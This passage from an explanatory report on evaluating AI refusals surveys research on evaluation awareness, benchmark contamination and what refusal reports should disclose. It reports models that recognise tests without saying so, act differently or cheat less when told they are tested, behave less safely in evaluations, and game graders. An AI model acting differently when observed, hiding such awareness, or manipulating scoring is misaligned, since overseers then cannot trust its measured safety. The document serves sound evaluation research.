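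The paper reports a margin of error of only 0.7 points for the 34.7% figure, which assumes that the 17,889 answers to 55 prompts are independent. Some prompts led to far more remarks about testing than others. When every prompt counts equally, the difference between answers that don't mention a test and those that mention a suspected refusal test falls from 45 points to 35.

That is still a large difference, but it doesn't show that the suspicion caused the refusals. Remarks about testing may be more likely to appear in reasoning that is already heading toward a refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri also tested for a causal effect by inserting such remarks into the model's reasoning, but their paper is inconsistent about the direction of the result.

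Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for the cause inside the models. They compared each neuron's activity in sentences that mentioned a test with its activity in the other sentences of the same reasoning, and selected the 5,000 neurons that differed most. They then held those neurons at their average activity in the other sentences. Before this change, between 12.6% and 51.8% of answers mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterwards, at most 1.4% did. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

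In QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model, refusals also fell, even among answers that had never mentioned a test. The model's written remarks about being tested explained only 4–10% of the decrease. About half of the decrease disappeared when the researchers preserved the part of the neurons' output along the model's refusal direction. So many of the neurons seem to contribute directly to refusal, in addition to any role in recognizing tests. An evaluator who suppresses test awareness and sees fewer refusals can't conclude that the model had been refusing because of the test.

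Other results are mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that remarks about testing had little causal effect on how open reasoning models behaved on benchmarks, while Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks raised refusals by Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that a model may instead comply more readily with a harmful request if it infers that nothing real is at stake.

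Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied OpenAI agents that came across warnings or restrictions during long tasks. All six models behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective shifted its score substantially in one direction, and naming a wrong objective shifted it in the other. The results suggest that what a model thinks an evaluator is looking for matters more than whether it suspects a test, though the study did not test refusals.

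### Checking for test awareness

The simplest check is to run each prompt with and without a line saying that it is part of a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that added such a line to a task designed to tempt a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task and measured cheating, but the method would work just as well for refusals. Given Hsu and Arnesen's results, the evaluator should also try a line that names refusal as the objective and one that names a different objective.

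If the added line changes nothing, the model may behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or it may have assumed it was being tested even without the line. Reading its reasoning won't settle which, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy think tank IAPS, cites UK government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

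A model can also still act differently in tests after it stops mentioning them. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to use a harmless programming habit more often in settings that looked like evaluations. After they resampled the main model's reasoning to remove every detected mention of testing, a gap of 7 percentage points remained between evaluation and ordinary settings. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points.

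It is therefore better to make the test look less like a test. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes having a new model continue real conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing. Ordinary conversations contain few attacks, so deployment simulation can't replace the 600 prompts. But an evaluator could place some of those prompts partway through realistic conversations and compare the refusal rates with those for the same prompts sent alone. The added conversation may weaken refusals, so the evaluator should also test the harmless twins and a model without the defense both ways.

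### Contamination by the remedy it defeats

Readers of a refusal score also need to know what the developer's training data contained. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types by which precautions fail against it. At least the main remedy for each type fails against the type below it. The paper's examples come from tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the last column gives the nearest equivalent for refusals.

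| Type | What reaches the model | Remedy that fails | Equivalent in a refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | None; keeping items private works | A benchmark's attack prompt, or a rewording of it, in safety training |
| Derivative | The source from which someone wrote the item | Keeping items private | Forum templates that a private test also uses |
| Temporal | The later event that settles the answer | Controlling the item's sources | Almost none, since the right response doesn't depend on later events |
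| Distributional | The general pattern of the items | Writing new items after the cutoff | Hundreds of role-play attacks much like the new one |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Every precaution about training data | A model with web access finding the benchmark |

A private test set therefore addresses only direct contamination. For distributional contamination, Angulo and colleagues recommend settling on a set of changes that preserve what the test measures before scoring, then reporting the score with and without them. Rewording the attacks tests for reliance on surface cues, but a family-level detector would still pass, so a refusal test also needs the left-out family.

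The scheme leaves out test awareness by definition, because recognizing a test gives the model no information about an answer. It also excludes grader gaming, in which a model manipulates the scoring instead of finding the answer. Angulo and colleagues take this distinction from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. For refusals, however, recognizing the test may be enough to score well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Deckenbach and colleagues found that training models on documents about how evaluations work made them score as safer, even though the models did not remark on being tested. Removing every test prompt from the training data may therefore not be enough if papers about the test remain.

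### What a report should disclose

Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check what 38 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations disclosed. Only 13% fully described how hard the evaluators had tried to get good results, including the number of attempts, although 92% gave at least some of this information. 5% fully reported their controls for direct contamination, and no document covered all five types. These percentages are rough because the coders gave the same rating for attempts and set-up in only 48% of the documents used to measure agreement.

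Their proposed disclosure form is for capability scores. A report on refusals would need somewhat different entries:

- **Dates:** when pretraining and safety training ended, when the developer released the model, when each attack first became public, and when the evaluator ran the test.
- **Attempts:** how many each request received in each condition, and what counted as a success.
- **Judge error:** the share of harmless answers flagged and harmful answers missed, measured separately for published, reworded and newer attacks.
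- **Over-refusal:** refusals of harmless twins, both plain and inside attack strings.
- **Developer exposure:** which prompts, attack families and descriptions of the test the developer had seen, including any that the evaluator shared or sold.
- **System tested:** whether guard models and standing instructions were active.
- **Test awareness:** how refusals changed when the evaluator mentioned a test or made the setting more realistic.

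Judge error affects the crossed comparison as it does the generalization gap. With the error rates Maple and colleagues report, the 22-point reduction would be measured as about 10 points, even if the judge were equally accurate in all four conditions.

An outside evaluator can't fill in every entry, because only the developer can say when safety training ended and which attacks it included. Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an answer but ask for the reason, which may be that nobody outside the company could check, that the evaluator didn't check, or that the information is confidential. An evaluator can always measure over-refusal and judge error, so "unknown" for those entries means that nobody measured them.
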